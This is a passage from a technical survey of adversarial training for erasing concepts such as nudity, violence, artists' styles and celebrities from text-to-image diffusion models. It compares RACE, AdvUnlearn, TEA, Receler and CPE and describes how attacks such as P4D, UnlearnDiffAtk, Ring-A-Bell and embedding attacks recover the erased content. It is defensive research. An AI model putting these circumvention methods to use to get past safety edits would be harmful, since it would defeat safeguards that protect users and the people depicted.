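For Van Gogh, the resistance carried over almost completely, with P4D succeeding on 26% of the prompts against ESD and on none against RACE. For nudity, its success rate fell by 33 percentage points, but P4D still succeeded on nearly half of the prompts. The drop for churches is also too large to be due to chance.

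The results for violence and illegal activity are much weaker. With 101 and 98 prompts, the drops of 11 and 5 points could be due to chance if the samples are treated as independent. RACE's small gain on violence also came with the highest (worst) FID in the table.

Quality fell least for the painter's style. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because they followed ESD in training only the cross-attention layers for styles and the other layers for everything else. They also suggest that related concepts overlap inside the model, so erasing the surroundings of one damages its neighbours. Their tests on objects are consistent with this. After RACE erased parachutes, a classifier recognised the other object classes in 41% of images, compared with 57% after ESD alone. The figures were 35% and 45% for golf balls, and 53% and 57% for churches.

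### Why broad concepts resist

RACE searches only near the embedding of the concept's name. This works when the name covers the concept well. Van Gogh imitations nearly all share a recognisable look, and most prompts for them contain the painter's name. But "violence" covers many scenes that look nothing alike, and prompts can describe any of them without using the word. The embeddings of those prompts may differ from that of "violence" by more than 0.1 in at least one entry, which would put them outside the search.

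Kim and colleagues checked how well each keyword fits the harmful images by measuring the CLIP score between the keyword and images that the unedited model generated from the test prompts. The scores were 0.658 for "nudity", 0.533 for "violence" and 0.526 for "illegal act", and the attack success rate had fallen by about 30, 11 and 5 points, respectively. This pattern fits the explanation, but three concepts are too few to establish a relationship.

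The test adds to the difficulty because the Q16 detector flags harmful images of any kind, including some that the word "violence" hardly describes. Even without an attack, 27% of the violence prompts and 29% of the illegal-activity prompts succeeded against ESD, about twice the rate for nudity. Some of what looks like weak robustness is therefore incomplete erasure.

Yin and colleagues' results from their own inner attack also suggest that the problem lies in the search. For violence and illegal activity, the images from the attacked embeddings strayed from the concept in every round, so the outer step was erasing something other than the intended target. The team had designed its search to stay closer to the concept's meaning, but UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded on 73% of the illegal-activity prompts against the finished model.

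*AEGIS* (2026) offers a related hypothesis, that the adversarial prompts used in training lie near the centre of the concept's meaning. If so, each round erases the same central region. That region covers most of a narrow concept but misses many examples of a broad one.

The small search area is also a limitation for narrow concepts if an attacker can supply any vector. *SuMa* (2025) finds RACE still vulnerable to the embedding attack CCE, and Yin and colleagues measured a 71% success rate for CCE on nudity.

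### A weight penalty and added synonyms

Kim and colleagues tried two changes to RACE, one to recover image quality and one to erase more. They tested both on nudity. The first adds a penalty to the loss,

$$L_{\text{RACE}}+\lambda\|\theta-\theta^*\|_1,\qquad\lambda=0.1,$$

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the edited and the original weights. It discourages changes that do little for erasure. The second leaves the loss alone and erases three more words along with "nudity". These are "nude", "nsfw" and "bare", the nearest terms according to CLIP's text encoder.

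| Model | Ordinary prompts | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% | 75% | 80% | 0.793 | 18.88 |
| RACE | 5% | 49% | 47% | 0.745 | 25.16 |
| RACE with weight penalty | 7% | 60% | 62% | 0.759 | 24.42 |
| RACE with synonyms | 2% | 42% | 46% | 0.720 | 30.97 |

The penalty sacrifices too much robustness for a small gain in image quality. It recovered less than one of the six FID points that RACE had lost, but gave up 15 of the 33 points that RACE had gained against UnlearnDiffAtk. Kim and colleagues tried only one value of $\lambda$, so a different strength might work better.

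The synonyms raised FID by almost six points and lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate by one point, or one or two of the 142 prompts. The rate under P4D fell by seven points, which could also be due to chance. Since Kim and colleagues chose the words for their closeness to "nudity", the extra searches probably overlapped heavily with the original ones.

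## Why train the text encoder instead of the denoiser?

Zhang and colleagues first trained the denoiser in AdvUnlearn, as ESD and RACE do. They switched to the text encoder after finding that this gave either robustness or good images, but not both.

### Adversarial training on the denoiser

The first version of AdvUnlearn applied ESD's loss to the inputs its inner attack found. For nudity, this cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 73.24% to 43.48%, but FID rose from 18.18 to 26.48. RACE got similar results with a different inner attack, so the increase in FID probably comes from combining ESD with adversarial training and has little to do with the choice of attack.

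Zhang and colleagues trace the damage to ESD's loss, which has no term to preserve other concepts. Ordinary ESD does limited damage without one because its edit is modest. Adversarial training adds an inner attack that keeps supplying new inputs to suppress, and suppressing each one disturbs the shared weights further.

Their remedy comes from image classification, where extra unlabelled photographs help an adversarially trained classifier regain accuracy on ordinary images. The counterpart for a diffusion model is a retain set, a list of prompts unrelated to the target concept on which the model should behave as before. The outer loss becomes

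$$\ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta,c^*)=\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\tilde c\sim\mathcal C_{\text{retain}}}\left[\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\tilde c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\tilde c,t)\|_2^2\right].$$

The first term is ESD's loss at the attacked input $c^*$. The second, weighted by $\gamma$, penalises any difference between the edited and original models' noise predictions for a prompt $\tilde c$ from the retain set. As in ESD, the frozen original model supplies the target, so training needs no images.

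The retain set improved image quality, lowering FID to 19.88, but the attack success rate rose back to 64.79%. The attack succeeded on 92 of the 142 prompts, compared with 104 for ESD without adversarial training. Chance could explain a gap of that size between two independent samples, so the inner attack had almost no measurable benefit on the denoiser.

### Where the retain prompts come from

The retain set contains 243 prompts, all of the form "a photo of" followed by the name of an object. Zhang and colleagues took the names from the classes of existing image collections, then used a language model such as GPT-4 to screen out anything related to the target concept. For an object such as a church, the language model only had to look for the word and its synonyms. Nudity needed a looser instruction because a prompt can produce it without naming it, so they asked the language model to flag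 prompts likely to lead to sensitive images, such as those that dwell on attractive clothing or parts of the body. Each training step uses five prompts drawn at random from those that remain.

The screening matters because the two terms of the loss can conflict. If the original model sometimes draws a nude for a retain prompt, the retain term trains the edited model to keep doing so. With object names from COCO, screening lowered the attack success rate on nudity from 38.03% to 21.13% (in the final version of the method, which trains the text encoder), and FID hardly changed. With the same number of names from ImageNet, screening helped less, lowering the rate from 51.41% to 45.07%. The choice between COCO and ImageNet mattered at least as much as the screening, and it is not obvious why COCO names protect so much better.

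The weight $\gamma$ controls the same trade-off. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.7 improved the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300 but also raised the attack success rate from about 13% to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects. Their main result, an attack success rate of 21.13%, appears in both comparisons, so they probably chose the settings on the same prompts they used for the final test. The rate might be somewhat higher on new prompts.

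### Moving the training to the encoder

The final version trains only the text encoder and keeps the denoiser frozen. In each of 1,000 training rounds, the attack first places a random vector in front of the concept's name, as if it were an extra token, and adjusts it in 30 small steps to lower the attack loss. The encoder then processes this extended prompt, the denoiser takes the encoder's output as input, and the loss above is used to update the encoder's weights.

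AdvUnlearn has to attack the text encoder's input instead of attacking the text embedding like RACE, because a vector inserted after the encoder never passes through the weights that training can change. This training therefore doesn't cover an attacker who can write text embeddings directly.

| Trained part | Inner attack | Retain set | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | no | no | 100% | 16.70 |
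| Denoiser (ESD) | no | no | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| Denoiser | yes | no | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| Denoiser | yes | yes | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| Text encoder, ESD's loss only | no | no | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| Text encoder (AdvUnlearn) | yes | yes | 21.13% | 19.34 |

The fifth row is the control for the retain set, with the encoder trained on ESD's loss alone. Attacks on this model succeeded only five times in 142, but its FID of 59.10 means that it has largely lost the ability to draw ordinary scenes. With the retain set, attacks succeed more often, but the pictures are usable.

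The same row shows that an encoder trained without the inner attack resisted UnlearnDiffAtk better than the encoder trained with it in every round. Some of that resistance comes from the damage, but the comparison has no encoder trained with the retain set and without the attack. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement from 64.79% to 21.13% came from the attack and how much came from training the encoder instead of the denoiser.

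For styles and objects, AdvUnlearn beat ESD on both measures:

| Erased concept | Attack success, ESD | Attack success, AdvUnlearn | FID, ESD | FID, AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 36% | 2% | 18.71 | 16.96 |
| Church | 60% | 6% | 20.95 | 18.06 |
| Parachute | 58% | 14% | 21.40 | 17.78 |
| Tench (a fish) | 48% | 4% | 18.12 | 17.26 |
| Garbage truck | 26% | 8% | 24.81 | 17.92 |

These gaps are large enough to survive samples of 50 prompts, and on churches and parachutes they are wider than RACE's.

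For nudity, AdvUnlearn harms the model's general image generation more than its FID suggests. Its CLIP score was 0.290, compared with 0.302 for ESD and 0.311 for the unedited model, so its images matched their captions less well. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) also reports scores on TIFA, a benchmark that checks whether the objects, colours, counts and relations in a prompt appear in the image. The unedited model scored 76.3 and AdvUnlearn 63.1.

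They link the loss to a change in the encoder's output. Suppose each of $B$ harmless prompts has an embedding $u_i$, scaled to length one, and $\bar u$ is the average. The spread is

$$S=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|u_i-\bar u\|_2^2,$$

and AdvUnlearn's spread was 0.72 times the original encoder's. Prompts that used to be far apart had moved closer together, which leaves the denoiser less to go on when it has to tell three dogs from two. A retain term like AdvUnlearn's checks each prompt separately against the original model and does nothing to preserve the distances between prompts. Yousaf and colleagues tested the idea on DES, an encoder method without an inner attack, by adding penalties that keep the spread and the similarities between neighbouring prompts. TIFA rose from 71.6 to 75.4, and attacks still succeeded only 1.2% of the time on average. They did not repeat the repair on AdvUnlearn,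 but the result suggests that a better retain term could recover much of what it lost.

### Is the concept stored in the encoder?

Zhang and colleagues gave three reasons for training the encoder: it is smaller, concepts are concentrated there, and other models can reuse it.

The text encoder's smaller size is a valid but weak reason to train it instead of the denoiser. It has about a seventh of the denoiser's parameters and was expected to converge faster, but every step of the inner attack still has to run the whole frozen denoiser forwards and backwards. A round took 79 seconds on one GPU, or nearly 22 hours for the full 1,000 rounds. Replacing the 30-step attack with a single step cuts a round to 12 seconds, which saves far more time than a smaller module could, but loses some robustness.

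The claim that knowledge of a concept is concentrated in one layer of the text encoder rests on *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which used causal tracing. They generated an image from a caption, then added noise to the token embedding of the subject so that the model no longer drew it. Next they copied the activations of a single layer from the clean run into the corrupted one and checked whether the image matched the caption again. In the denoiser, many layers could restore the image, and these layers differed between styles, objects, colours and actions. In the encoder, only the first self-attention layer could restore it, and only at the last token of the subject's name. They then removed styles and objects by recomputing one weight matrix in that layer, which took less than a second. The same edit was ineffective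 in every other layer of the encoder.

This experiment locates where the encoder processes a thing's name, not where the model stores its appearance. Basu and colleagues also added noise to the entire text embedding and found that restoring certain denoiser layers still brought the picture back. The denoiser can evidently draw the subject without a usable text embedding if something activates the right layers. Training the encoder blocks the usual way of triggering that ability but doesn't remove it.

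They also did not trace nudity, which behaves differently from styles and objects. Zhang and colleagues trained only the first $N$ of the encoder's 12 layers and varied $N$. For styles and objects, training the first layer alone gave satisfactory robustness and image quality, as the tracing result would predict. For nudity, the first few layers were not enough, and robustness kept improving as they trained more layers, with a slight loss of image quality.

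Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) ran into the same problem in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*. When they applied the single-layer formula to nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded on 53.52% of prompts and image quality fell. They suggest that nudity is more abstract than a style or an object because it emerges from a combination of cues, such as posture and how much skin is visible. The encoder's early layers seem to hold a loose collection of features, which the later layers combine into a meaning.

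HiRM complicates the conclusion that erasing nudity requires updating many layers. It updates only the first block of the encoder but measures its loss at the last one, pulling the final vectors of nudity-related prompts towards harmless or random directions. It uses no inner attack or retain set, and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 19.01% of prompts with harmless directions and 22.54% with random ones. These rates look similar to AdvUnlearn's, but the attack was probably weaker, since it succeeded on only 78.17% of prompts against the unedited model, compared with 100% in AdvUnlearn's test. Still, updating the first layer alone seems able to achieve more than the AdvUnlearn ablation implies, because the ablation shows only that AdvUnlearn's own loss needs many layers to erase nudity.

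The tracing result also depends on the architecture. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) again found a single decisive layer in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SD-XL, which combines two CLIP-type encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 language model. They concluded that such a layer appears only when a model relies on one CLIP encoder alone. Most newer generators do not, so the argument that knowledge is concentrated in one layer applies mainly to older models.

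### Reusing the trained encoder

Because AdvUnlearn doesn't change the denoiser, its encoder can be used in any model built around the same CLIP encoder. Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder once, to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then put it into three other models without further training, including the community models DreamShaper and Protogen.

| Model | Attack success, own encoder | Attack success, AdvUnlearn encoder | FID, own encoder | FID, AdvUnlearn encoder |
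|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 16.86 | 19.27 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 23.01 | 27.40 |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 20.63 | 24.47 |

The trained encoder works as well with version 1.5 as with version 1.4, which is unsurprising because the two are closely related. On DreamShaper, the attack still succeeds on six prompts in ten. The encoder learned to produce vectors that one particular denoiser turns into harmless pictures, and a denoiser with different weights probably turns some of those vectors into different pictures. Reusing the encoder is convenient for a company that runs several related models on its own servers. It is less useful for a model that people download, since they can put the old encoder back.

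Erasure in the text encoder can also be combined with erasure in the denoiser. Lee and colleagues put their HiRM encoder into FLUX, a newer generator that reads both CLIP and T5. On one set of Ring-A-Bell prompts, the attack success rate fell from 88.42% to 37.89%, even though the T5 encoder was unchanged. An ESD-trained denoiser alone gave 41.05% on the same prompts, and the two together gave 12.63%, with almost no change in the CLIP score.

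### TEA: a game with a discriminator

If the text encoder is the right part to train, the denoiser may not be needed during training at all. *TEA* (Text Encoder Alignment, August 2026) trains without it, never generating an image or predicting noise.

Each training example pairs a prompt describing the concept with a harmless "anchor" prompt. For nudity, a language model wrote 50 concept prompts and five anchors for each, which keep the scene but put the subject in, for example, a summer dress. A small two-layer network, the discriminator, takes the encoder's vector for each token and estimates the probability $D$ that it came from a concept prompt. Training alternates between the discriminator, which learns to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and the encoder, which learns to make the discriminator mistake concept prompts for anchors.

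Write $h_t$ for the encoder's vector at token $t$, $h_t^*$ for the original encoder's vector, and $C$ and $A$ for the tokens of the concept and anchor prompts. The encoder minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t\in C}-\log\big(1-D(h_t)\big)+\lambda_{\text{pres}}\,\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\big(1-\cos(h_t,h_t^*)\big),$$

with weights of 0.5 and 1 for nudity. The first term is small when the discriminator takes concept tokens for anchor tokens. The second keeps the anchors where the original encoder put them, so that the encoder cannot win by moving the harmless prompts towards the concept.

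Both kinds of prompt pass through the current encoder at every step. When the anchor vectors came from the frozen original encoder, the discriminator quickly became too good and its feedback stopped helping the current encoder. The game also has to cover every token in the prompt, even words that both prompts share. Because each vector also reflects the earlier words, "woman" after "nude" has a different vector from "woman" alone. When the game covered only the words that name the concept, the average attack success rate on three lists of adversarial prompts rose from 1.14% to 11.76%.

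The theoretical motivation is a bound borrowed from research on adapting classifiers to new data. Let $R_C$ and $R_A$ be the probabilities that the edited model draws the concept for a random concept prompt and a random anchor prompt. Then

$$R_C\le R_A+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H},$$

where $d_{\mathcal H}$ is twice the largest difference between the shares of concept and anchor embeddings that any classifier in a family $\mathcal H$ would label "concept". The reasoning is that the frozen denoiser followed by a nudity detector is itself a classifier of embeddings. If no classifier can separate the two kinds, the denoiser cannot treat them differently either.

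The bound holds only if $\mathcal H$ includes classifiers as complex as the denoiser and detector combined, but TEA's discriminator is a tiny network that processes one token at a time. The bound also applies to prompts drawn at random from a distribution, whereas an attacker searches for the worst prompt. A linear classifier found concept and anchor prompts harder to tell apart after TEA than after DES, but the two methods had almost the same attack success rate (1.14% and 1.18%), so this measure of separability does not closely track robustness in these encoders.

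*TEA* reports the following for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaging the success rate over the MMA, Ring-A-Bell and P4D prompt lists:

| | Unedited | AdvUnlearn | TEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 92.58% | 1.38% | 1.14% |
| FID | not given | 14.37 | 13.96 |
| CLIP score (×100) | 31.45 | 29.17 | 30.72 |
| Training time | none | about 15 hours | about 5 seconds |

The success rates are too close to rank the methods, and AdvUnlearn did slightly better on the P4D list. The rates are far below AdvUnlearn's 21.13% under UnlearnDiffAtk, as expected for ready-made lists. When the attacks used the model's gradients, they succeeded less often against TEA than against any other method tested. TEA's clear advantages are in CLIP score, where it recovers about two thirds of what AdvUnlearn loses, and in training time, which is about 10,000 times shorter.

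TEA is faster because it trains against a classifier applied directly to the encoder's output, whereas AdvUnlearn searches for bad inputs and has to run the denoiser at each step of the search. AdvUnlearn protects utility by comparing noise predictions on prompts about unrelated objects, while TEA only preserves the encoder's output for its anchor prompts, most of which describe clothed women. This narrow protection seems to have been enough for TEA's CLIP score on everyday captions, but a CLIP score can miss the kind of damage that Yousaf and colleagues found with TIFA, and *TEA* does not report TIFA results.

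After AdvUnlearn erased one celebrity, a detector found a face in only 70.8% of the images generated for that person's name, so part of its apparent success at erasure came from not drawing a face. With TEA, the detector found a face in at least 96.8% of images, whether the encoder had erased one, five or ten celebrities. With ten erased, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 4% of the time against TEA and 6% against AdvUnlearn, a difference of one image in 50.

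TEA also works on newer architectures. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three text encoders, it lowered the average attack success rate from 42.79% to 7.49%. Reusing two of those encoders in FLUX without further training lowered the rate there from 66.24% to 24.51%. The Ring-A-Bell attack still succeeded 48.10% of the time on FLUX according to NudeNet, but many of the flagged images showed clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. When judged by LlavaGuard, a vision-language model, the rate was 16.46%.

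## Can a small added module do the erasing?

ESD, RACE and AdvUnlearn change weights that the model also uses to generate everything else. Receler and the Concept Pinpoint Eraser (CPE) instead freeze the whole model and train a small added module to suppress the target concept. Both train this module against an inner attack.

### How Receler works

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) places a small network, called an adapter, after each cross-attention layer of the denoiser. The adapter produces a vector for every location in the image, and the model adds it to the layer's output. Together, the adapters have about three million weights, or 0.37% of the U-Net's size. Training changes only the adapters, so someone who holds the model's weights can undo the erasure by deleting the adapters.

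Huang and colleagues argue that methods such as UCE, which edit only the key and value matrices, break the link between one word and its image but miss other words for the same concept. A model with "car" erased may still draw a jeep. An adapter after the cross-attention layer works on image features, which should be similar whichever word produced them.

Training uses three losses. Write $\psi$ for the adapters' weights and $\theta^*$ for the frozen original weights. The inner attack learns a soft prompt $a$, a set of vectors that can take any value and need not match real words. It appends them to the concept's text embedding $c$ and adjusts them to minimise

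$$L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb E\left[\|\epsilon_{\theta^*,\psi}(z_t,[c;a],t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)\|_2^2\right].$$

AdvUnlearn later used this attack loss with a different search space. RACE shifts each entry of the embedding by at most 0.1, while Receler leaves the concept's own vectors unchanged and adds new ones of any size. Each new vector adds a key and a value in cross-attention, which the search can use to work around the adapters.

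The erasure loss, $L_{\text{erase}}$, is ESD's loss applied at the attacked input, so it has the same form as RACE's, with $[c;a]$ in place of $c+\delta$.

The third loss, concept-localized regularization, protects the rest of the image. While the frozen model predicts the noise for the concept's name, its cross-attention layers record how strongly each location attends to that name. Receler averages these maps over the layers that work at a quarter of the latent's width and height (16 × 16 cells). It then sets a mask $M$ to 1 wherever the average reaches a threshold and to 0 elsewhere. If $o^l$ is the output of the adapter at layer $l$, and $\tilde M$ is the mask enlarged to that layer's resolution, the loss over all $L$ layers is

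$$L_{\text{reg}}=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left\|o^l\odot(1-\tilde M)\right\|^2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. The adapters pay a penalty for any change outside the concept's region and none for changes inside it. Unlike AdvUnlearn's retain term, this needs no list of unrelated prompts, and the attention maps come from a prediction that the erasure loss requires anyway.

Each round draws a partly denoised latent, updates the soft prompt several times with the adapters fixed, then updates the adapters once on $L_{\text{erase}}$ and $L_{\text{reg}}$. At one point the paper's main text also includes $L_{\text{adv}}$ in the adapters' loss, but that would teach them to restore the concept, and the pseudocode uses $L_{\text{reg}}$ instead.

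### Why the two additions help each other

Huang and colleagues erased each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of animal and vehicle images, in a separate model. ChatGPT wrote 50 descriptions per class, many of which never name the class. An object detector checked 150 images of the erased class and 50 of each of the other nine classes. The table shows the averages over the ten models.

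| Model | Erased class detected | Other classes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, unedited | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| ESD | 39.9% | 75.9% |
| Adapters with the erasure loss only | 34.9% | 77.4% |
| Adapters with localization | 26.3% | 79.8% |
| Adapters with adversarial prompts | 20.9% | 76.2% |
| Receler (both) | 17.6% | 82.1% |

The adapters alone do only slightly better than ESD, so most of the improvement comes from the two additions. Their benefits for erasure overlap, since adversarial prompts lower detection of the erased class by 14 points on their own but by 8.7 points once localization is in place. The last step, from 20.9% to 17.6%, is close to the smallest difference that can be reliably detected with 1,500 images.

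For the other classes, the two additions make each other more useful. Adversarial prompts alone make the result 1.2 points worse, but they improve it by 2.3 points when combined with localization. This is probably because the search keeps producing new inputs, and without a mask the adapters can suppress the concept by damaging the whole picture. The mask prevents this, so the adapters have to change the features in the region where the concept appears.

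The same reasoning could explain why localization improves erasure even without an attack, which is surprising because the loss only restricts the adapters. Rewording a prompt probably changes the features in the concept's region less than it changes the rest of the scene, so a correction tied to those features should carry over better to new descriptions.

Receler erases concepts more reliably than ESD and UCE when prompts are paraphrased. With the plain prompt "a photo of" and the class name, the detector found the erased class in 14.9% of Receler's images and in 17.1% for both ESD and UCE. With the longer descriptions, the rate rose to 39.9% for ESD and 42.4% for UCE, but only to 17.6% for Receler. Receler's results varied widely around that average. After erasure, the detector found cats in only 0.7% of images but still found automobiles in 62%.

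*Concept Corrector* (2025), which proposes checking images during generation, argues that Receler suppresses features through concept words that may not appear in a user's prompt. This fairly describes training, where the attacked input always contains the concept's name, but the finished adapters don't require the name and often work without it, as the paraphrase results show.

The mask may also suit objects, which occupy a region of the image, better than painters' styles, which cover all of it. *Concept Corrector* uses a localized mask for concepts that appear in the image's structure and replacement across the whole image for those that appear in its details.

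### Learned prompts, nudity and violence

Under the P4D attack, models erased with Receler generated the erased CIFAR-10 class in 13.7% of images on average, compared with 48.1% for ESD and 53.8% for UCE. For nudity, the rates were 31.2% for Receler, 54.3% for ESD and 51.9% for UCE.

Ring-A-Bell's results were much more uneven, with a success rate of 1.1% on nudity and 59.2% on violence. Part of the gap may come from the training set-up. Huang and colleagues trained one model on nudity alone and another on all the remaining inappropriate categories together, from hate to self-harm, so the second model had a much more varied target. But RACE also did badly on violence when it was the only concept erased, which suggests that the breadth of the concept is itself a problem. Localization may also help less here, since violence often lies in what several figures are doing to one another, and an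 attention map for the word may not pick out a clear region. Training a Receler model on violence alone would help to separate these explanations.

The 1.1% also overstates how safe the nudity model is, since P4D, a white-box attack, succeeded nearly a third of the time.

The adversarial training made less difference on ordinary prompts. Across I2P, detectors flagged 27.0% of Receler's images as inappropriate, compared with 32.8% for ESD and 48.9% for the unedited model. NudeNet detected 353 exposed body parts for Receler and 382 for ESD.

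### CPE: a correction that switches itself off

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, begin with an argument about why edits to the cross-attention matrices harm other concepts. Suppose an edit adds $\Delta W$ to a key or value matrix. For a text embedding $E$, written with one column per token, the keys or values change by $\Delta W E$, and the size of this change bounds how far the layer's output can move. If the tokens of other concepts follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions with weights $\pi_r$, means $\mu_r$ and variances $\sigma_r^2$, then on average

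$$\mathbb E\left[\|\Delta W E\|_F^2\right]=C\,\|\Delta W\|_F^2+\sum_r\pi_r\|\Delta W\mu_r\|_F^2,$$

where $C$ grows with the variances. Erasing a concept requires a large $\Delta W$, and a large $\Delta W$ raises the first term for everything else.

The argument concerns an upper bound on the change, so it shows that such edits aren't guaranteed to be harmless, but not that they must do damage. It also assumes that embeddings vary equally in all directions. If real embeddings vary little in some directions, a large edit confined to those directions could do little harm.

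CPE's remedy is a correction that shrinks to almost nothing unless the prompt contains the target concept. To each key and value projection $WE$ it adds

$$R(E)=U_4^TU_3\,E\,A\,S(v^TEA),\qquad A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(U_1E)^T(U_2E)}{\sqrt m}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens and the $U$ matrices and the vector $v$ are learned. The table $A$ mixes information between tokens, so that "Bill" followed by "Clinton" produces a different vector from "Bill" followed by "Murray". The function $S$ turns each mixed vector into a gate value between 0 and 1. The product $U_4^TU_3$ is the correction itself, and the gate value scales it for each token. All the layers share $U_1$, $U_2$ and $v$, since whether a prompt names a concept does not depend on the layer. A module for one celebrity or style has about 75,000 weights.

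The erasure loss resembles ESD's but compares keys and values instead of noise predictions:

$$L_{\text{era}}=\mathbb E\left\|\big(WE_{\text{tar}}+R(E_{\text{tar}})\big)-\big(WE_{\text{sur}}-\eta W(E_{\text{tar}}-E_{\text{sur}})\big)\right\|^2.$$

Here $E_{\text{tar}}$ is the embedding of the target concept and $E_{\text{sur}}$ is the embedding of a surrogate. The surrogate is "a person" for a celebrity and "a person in modest clothing" for nudity. Receler has no explicit surrogate, and its replacements can be odd. In one example, two white puppies became two people in white furry clothes.

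To preserve other concepts, CPE penalises the size of $R(E_{\text{anc}})$ for a set of anchors, which are embeddings on which the correction should vanish. When the target is a celebrity, the anchors are the 50 most similar names from a pool of 500, plus 100 phrases close in meaning to "celebrities". Training also adds a little noise to the anchors and blends pairs of them, so that the module does not memorise the list. Using ten times the chosen noise level raised the share of images in which a detector recognised the erased celebrities from 0.37% to 23.56%, probably because the noisier anchors overlapped with the targets.

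### Why the gate needs adversarial training

A gate that opens only for a narrow set of inputs gives an attacker a new opening, since any prompt that draws the concept while keeping the gate shut will succeed. CPE therefore alternates erasure with an inner attack that learns several vectors tables $E_{\text{adv}}^n$, 16 for a celebrity and 64 for nudity. It adds each one to the target's embedding and minimises

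$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb E\left\|WE_n'+R(E_n')-WE_{\text{tar}}\right\|_F,\qquad E_n'=E_{\text{tar}}+E_{\text{adv}}^n,$$

so that the keys and values return to what the original model computed for the concept. The module then trains on these embeddings as well as the clean one. The loop runs for 5 stages for celebrities, 10 for styles and 20 for nudity.

UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity shows how much depends on this stage.

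| Model | Without adversarial stage | With adversarial stage |
|---|---|---|
| Correction without a gate | 79.58% | 52.82% |
| CPE's gated correction | 82.39% | 30.28% |

The gate improves robustness only when combined with the inner attack. The gated version then resists attacks far better than the ungated one, perhaps because it can respond strongly to the attacked embeddings without doing comparable harm on other inputs.

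Neither the attack nor the erasure loss runs the denoiser, so erasing a celebrity takes about 7 minutes, or under 2 minutes without the adversarial stage. But because the search looks for inputs that reproduce the original keys and values, it can miss an input that produces the concept through different ones. This may be why UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded on 43 of the 142 nudity prompts. AdvUnlearn's published figure is 30 of 142, and chance could explain the difference if the samples are treated as independent. On Van Gogh's style, neither UnlearnDiffAtk nor Ring-A-Bell succeeded on any of 50 prompts, and Ring-A-Bell also failed on every nudity prompt.

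CPE's clearer advantage is in what it preserves. With nudity erased, its model had a CLIP score of 31.19, compared with 31.34 for the unedited model, a far smaller drop than AdvUnlearn's two points. The results for erasing 50 celebrities at once are more striking, and they include a comparison with MACE, which combines a closed-form edit with a small added module for each concept.

| Model | Erased celebrities recognised | 100 other celebrities recognised | CLIP score on COCO |
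|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 91.35% | 90.86% | 31.34 |
| ESD-x | 7.30% | 10.39% | 29.55 |
| UCE | 0.09% | 34.42% | 20.13 |
| MACE | 3.29% | 84.64% | 30.38 |
| CPE | 0.37% | 88.26% | 31.29 |

Without the anchoring loss, recognition of the other celebrities fell to 72.54%. Lee and colleagues ran these ablations on the same celebrities as the main comparison, so CPE's settings probably suit this test slightly better than they would suit a new one.

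### Combining modules

Both methods can erase several concepts by training a module for each and combining the modules when the model generates an image. Receler averages the adapters' outputs, so a developer can choose any combination without retraining. But if only one of ten adapters responds to a prompt, averaging cuts its correction to a tenth of its strength. Huang and colleagues show sample images made with combined erasers, but these are not enough to judge how robust the combination is.

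CPE instead compares the gate values of all the modules at each token and adds only the correction with the highest value. A prompt that names one erased celebrity therefore receives the full correction from that celebrity's module, and the other modules add nothing at that token. This probably explains much of CPE's success with 50 concepts. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) points out that every concept needs its own trained module, so model size and training time grow with the number of concepts. For 100 artists, the modules add 0.9% to the model's size and take about 24 GPU hours to train.

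### Text or image features for the gate

CPE's gate depends only on the text embedding, so its value is the same at every denoising step, regardless of what appears in the image. All layers share the gate, so a prompt that keeps it shut avoids the correction in every layer. *DSS* (2026) finds that the cross-attention features in the middle of the U-Net are a more reliable basis for a gate than text. Sensitive words in a harmless prompt can open a text gate even when the image does not contain the concept, while the middle features follow the image more closely.

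Later methods act more directly on the image. *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), a follow-up to CPE, applies a gated module to image features and sets it from a few generation steps, without training. It can remove one concept from part of a picture and leave the others in place. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses attention maps much as Receler's mask does, but during generation, whereas Receler computes its mask only in training. At each denoising step, a trial pass finds the locations that still attend to traces of the erased concept, and a second pass weakens that attention there. This roughly doubles the denoiser's computation for every image.

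## Can robust erasure be computed without training?

CPE compares cross-attention keys and values, which are linear functions of the text embedding, but it still needs gradient steps because its gate is nonlinear. Without a gate, the attack and the erasure are both least-squares problems with closed-form solutions. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the two formulas in turn. Its method, RECE, takes 3.4 seconds.

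### The UCE edit

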